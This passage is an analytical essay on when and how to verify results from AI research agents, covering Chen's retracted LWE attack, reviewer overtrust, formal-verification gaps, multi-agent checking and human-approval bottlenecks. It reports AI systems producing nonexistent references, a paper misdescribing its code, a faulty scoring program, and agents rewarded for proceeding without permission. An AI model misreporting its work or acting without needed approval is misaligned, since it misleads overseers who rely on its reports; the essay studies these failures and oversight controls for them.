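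An error can make a paper look more convincing when every part of the paper is consistent with it. AI research systems work in stages that build on one another, so a mistaken summary of the literature can lead to a badly designed experiment and then to a misleading conclusion. AutoResearchClaw's three nonexistent references all came from one faulty entry in a file supplied with the system, which copied the entry into three different papers.

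Meng and colleagues, who work at Google, built ScientistOne, the system with the best results, to meet the standard that their audit applies. People confirmed the faults that the first three checks flagged, so those faults are probably real, but the audit could have missed others. One of ScientistOne's papers also described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the code was a simple routing method that never called a language model.

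### What a false theorem can cost

The third premise is easiest to assess in cryptography, where a theorem can determine which software people install. Many modern ciphers rely on the learning with errors problem (LWE), the task of recovering secret numbers from a long list of equations that are each slightly wrong. Smart writes in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that LWE is the basis for most of the algorithms that the US standards agency NIST has chosen to withstand quantum computers.

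In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that appeared to solve some versions of LWE in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, wrote that the result would be "an extremely big deal" if correct, although it did not quite break the main lattice-based ciphers, which rely on LWE and related problems. On 10 April D P (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, asked a forum on post-quantum cryptography whether the algorithm was valid and how great the risk was.

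Eight days after Chen's paper appeared, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in Step 9. Chen could not fix it and withdrew the central result, as Schneier (2024) reported in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*. An agent with permission to replace an organisation's ciphers could have spent those eight days making an expensive and pointless change, perhaps to a method that experts had studied less.

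The opposite mistake is to install a system because of a false proof that it is safe. A SNARG is a short certificate that a long computation was done correctly, and cryptographers have long wanted to build one assuming only that the learning with errors problem is hard. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev announced such a construction, and *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how AI helped detect a bug in their paper.

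People made both errors, and reviewers found both. The errors show how serious such mistakes can be more than how often AI would make them. Chen's case also shows that waiting for verification can do harm, because a correct attack would have called for a response. The eight-day wait mattered little in that case because no quantum computer was powerful enough to run the algorithm. Smart used the time to work out which systems the result would affect, which people can do before they know whether a proof is right.

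The failed attack may still have been useful. According to Schneier's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, took it as a sign that much remains to be discovered about quantum attacks on lattices. Craig Gentry, another leading cryptographer, thought that an attack that doesn't work changes nothing. Shamir's view supports doing more research, but neither view justifies replacing a cipher.

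### When checking repays its cost

The fourth premise can be put as a calculation. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error, times the chance of detecting it, times the loss it would cause, is greater than the effort of the check. Suppose that 5% of results are wrong, a check detects 80% of the wrong ones, and relying on a wrong result wastes 1,000 hours. The check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 hours on average, so it is worth doing if it takes 20 hours.

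This conclusion can withstand fairly large changes in any one figure.

| Quantity | In the example | Checking stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error | 5% | below 2.5% |
| Chance of detection | 80% | below 40% |
| Loss from a wrong result | 1,000 hours | below 500 hours |
| Cost of the check | 20 hours | above 40 hours |

A second 20-hour check of the same quality would save about eight hours on average, because only about 1% of the results that pass the first check are wrong. It would be worthwhile if a wrong result wasted 10,000 hours, since it would then save about 83 hours. Mathematicians can therefore reasonably accept one referee's report for an ordinary paper and ask for several independent checks of a result that thousands of others depend on.

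The people responsible for checking an AI agent's results may not be the ones harmed by its errors. Suppose a check takes 20 hours and saves 40 hours overall, but the company running the agent bears only a tenth of the harm from wrong results. The check would save the company only four hours, so it has little reason to do it, despite the overall benefit. This is an argument for requiring verification in high-stakes work instead of leaving the decision to whoever runs the agent.

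These figures are invented. Real ones are hard to obtain because error rates change with each model and few organisations have measured how many errors their reviewers catch.

### Reviewers who trust the machine

One objection to the fourth premise is that people also make mistakes and often trust machines too much. Mitchell and colleagues make the related point that people are more likely to trust a system when they shouldn't if it is usually right. As AI systems improve, reviewers see fewer errors and may stop looking for them.

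*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how well people judge AI advice. Explanations do not reliably help people tell good advice from bad. One exercise intended to expose a model's weaknesses only made people rely on it less overall. People who overestimate their own skill tend to ignore good advice. In a large behavioural study by Naito and Shirado, participants who regarded an AI as an authority on what would happen gave up guaranteed rewards, and the effect persisted even when its predictions had failed.

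Reviewers can also fail because they lack the right information. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave feedback to a coding agent but could see only what its program displayed. The agent never completed a whole task, because many faults in the code can produce the same visible result. It started making progress again once the feedback drew on the code itself.

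In the calculation above, a reviewer who detects only 30% of errors takes 20 hours to save 15. The check then wastes time, and it may do further harm if others rely on the reviewer's approval. The objection therefore holds against requiring only a signature. It is much weaker when the reviewer has a definite task, such as comparing a theorem with its formal statement or opening every source that supports a critical step.

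Organisations could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the work they review. Approval records alone cannot show this, because careful and careless approvals look the same. Changing what reviewers have to decide may also help. Ding and colleagues cite a large study in which people who chose from an AI's short list made better choices than either people or the AI did alone.

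### Could software do the checking?

If people are unreliable, checking the steps of a formal proof can largely be left to a proof assistant. Lean's kernel checks them better than a referee could, so a person who spent 20 hours rereading them would probably find nothing. Human verification therefore takes much less time, but people must still check that the formal statement matches the intended one. If there is a 2% chance that it doesn't, and a two-hour comparison detects 80% of such mismatches, the comparison saves an average of 16 hours in the example above.

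In practice, formal proofs can leave much of a system uncovered. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) examined two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, whose makers use formal verification. Thirteen vulnerabilities had escaped it, nine of them in code outside the proofs. Even flawless proofs would not have prevented one of these, a bug involving the order in which different computers store the bytes of a number, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

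*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), a response from the company behind libcrux, says that the company is revising its documentation to state more precisely what it verifies and what it assumes. Users need this information because those who believe the proofs cover everything will not know to test the unverified parts.

AI agents could also check one another. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system with an autonomous mode that takes only a goal in plain language. One agent chooses an open problem and writes a program to score solutions, a second tries to trick that program, others search for a better solution, and another checks the best one without seeing the scoring program. Ganesan ran this mode three times in October 2026, and each run cost between $7.59 and $9.97.

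The first run was about codes that can recover a 16-bit message after the loss of any two bits. The first agent took the record of 215 words from a recent paper. The auditing agent found codes with up to 223 words on a public leaderboard and rejected the task. Without this audit, which cost $1.32, the system would have rediscovered a known code and reported a new record. No person was involved, so this case counts against the claim that only people can catch such errors.

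In the second run, the system looked for a shorter sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 31 numbers in order. The record is 180 comparisons. By mistake, the first agent's scoring scheme gave higher marks to longer networks:

| Comparisons in the network | Score |
|---|---|
| 186 | 1.000 |
| 180, equal to the record | 0.455 |
| 179, a new record | 0.364 |

This scheme passed all the automated checks. The agent that wrote the report noticed two inconsistent scores but did not find out why. The mistake made no difference because nobody found a network with 179 comparisons. If an agent had found one, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the report.

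Ganesan had made the same mistake on a chip-design task, but noticed it and cancelled the run before any agent began to search. A person and an AI agent can therefore make the same mistake, and one near miss on each side is little evidence of which is the better checker. Both cases suggest adding a test to confirm that a solution known to be better gets a higher score.

All three autonomous runs equalled the record without beating it. This is weak evidence of what the system can do alone, since a system that beats the record in 30% of runs would still fail to beat it three times in a row about a third of the time. The improved records Ganesan reports came from other projects, in which Ganesan chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs. Throughout, the agents could search freely but could not publish, and Ganesan checked the results before posting them.

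### Fields without an exact checker

We cannot apply error rates from mathematics to other fields. Open problems are unusually hard, so an agent doing routine engineering may be wrong less often. A proof also fails if one necessary step is false, whereas a safety margin can compensate for a small error in an engineer's load calculation. On the other hand, developers can train a model to write better proofs by rewarding those that Lean accepts, and most fields lack such exact feedback.

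Ding and colleagues ranked eight kinds of check by how hard it is for an AI system to pass them without being right:

1. a formal proof;
2. a test that runs the code or measures each step;
3. a physical measurement or a simulation;
4. a comparison with cited sources;
5. a substitute measure, such as a score from a trained model;
6. the judgement of a human expert;
7. agreement among AI agents;
8. the model's opinion of its own work.

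Human judgement comes sixth because a persuasive report can mislead an expert. This ranking supports verification by people "with tools" more than verification by reading. An engineer who runs a simulation instead of only reading the agent's summary moves from a sixth-level check to a third-level one. Simulations can also be wrong about the world, so engineers usually need more than one kind of test.

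People can apply the better checks only if they have the necessary materials. In a sample of 24 systems that automate research, Ding and colleagues found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method of checking that a result was new. This last figure is less certain, because a second assessor who reclassified ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed about novelty checks only 60% of the time.

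Nine of the 24 systems used their results to choose what to do next. An outside check decided the next step in only one of them, CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020 that used physical measurements and predates agents based on language models. The other eight relied on internal scores or did not document an outside check. A system guided only by internal scores can improve them for a long time without learning anything true.

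Outside mathematics, the third and fourth premises therefore tend to support opposite conclusions about whether to check an agent's work. A wrong drug dose or a faulty control system can do far more harm than a false lemma, but the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes months and still leaves some doubt. The greater potential harm usually justifies the more demanding check. Where no available check would detect enough errors to make acting on the agent's result safe, it may be better not to act on it.

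### The queue for human attention

If a person must approve every result, human review may become the bottleneck. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 entries in arXiv's mathematics listings from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. The 2026 count was 11.9% higher than they would have expected from trends in other fields. They think AI is a likely cause, but their comparison cannot prove it.

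Refereeing all 11,820 additional entries at nine hours each would take about 106,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 84 people over those eight months. Some of these entries are papers that arXiv lists under several fields. Eighty-four people is not many worldwide, but only a handful of specialists can check a given paper, and they have other work to do.

Suppose that in the earlier example, waiting for the check also loses 30 hours of benefit whenever the result is right. This adds an average of 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 hours to the 20 hours of checking, for a total of 48.5, which is more than the check saves. If a wrong result would waste 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, the check saves an average of 400 hours and is still well worth the delay. The bottleneck objection is therefore sound when mistakes do little harm, and it is a good reason not to require human approval for everything an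 agent does.

People can also shorten the queue by checking results only when somebody wants to rely on them. Most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts can wait until a reader needs them. Software can first search for earlier versions of a result, test small cases and look for invented references, so that experts review only the manuscripts that pass. If an action is easy to reverse, an agent can try it on a small scale while the checking continues.

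Agents would also have to stop at the right moment, but current tests do little to encourage this. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that developers mostly score agents on whether they finish a task, which rewards agents for continuing without the evidence or permission they need. It proposes that an agent pause before its next action, state what is missing and suggest how to obtain it. An agent considering Chen's attack, for example, would report that no independent expert had confirmed the algorithm, and would leave the ciphers unchanged.

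However, an agent that mistakes a false proof for a true one has no reason to pause. *Designing for Doubt* therefore also calls for controls that operate while the agent is running. For the most serious actions, a simple control is to withhold the password or signing key until a named person has checked the result, which works even when the agent is confident and wrong.
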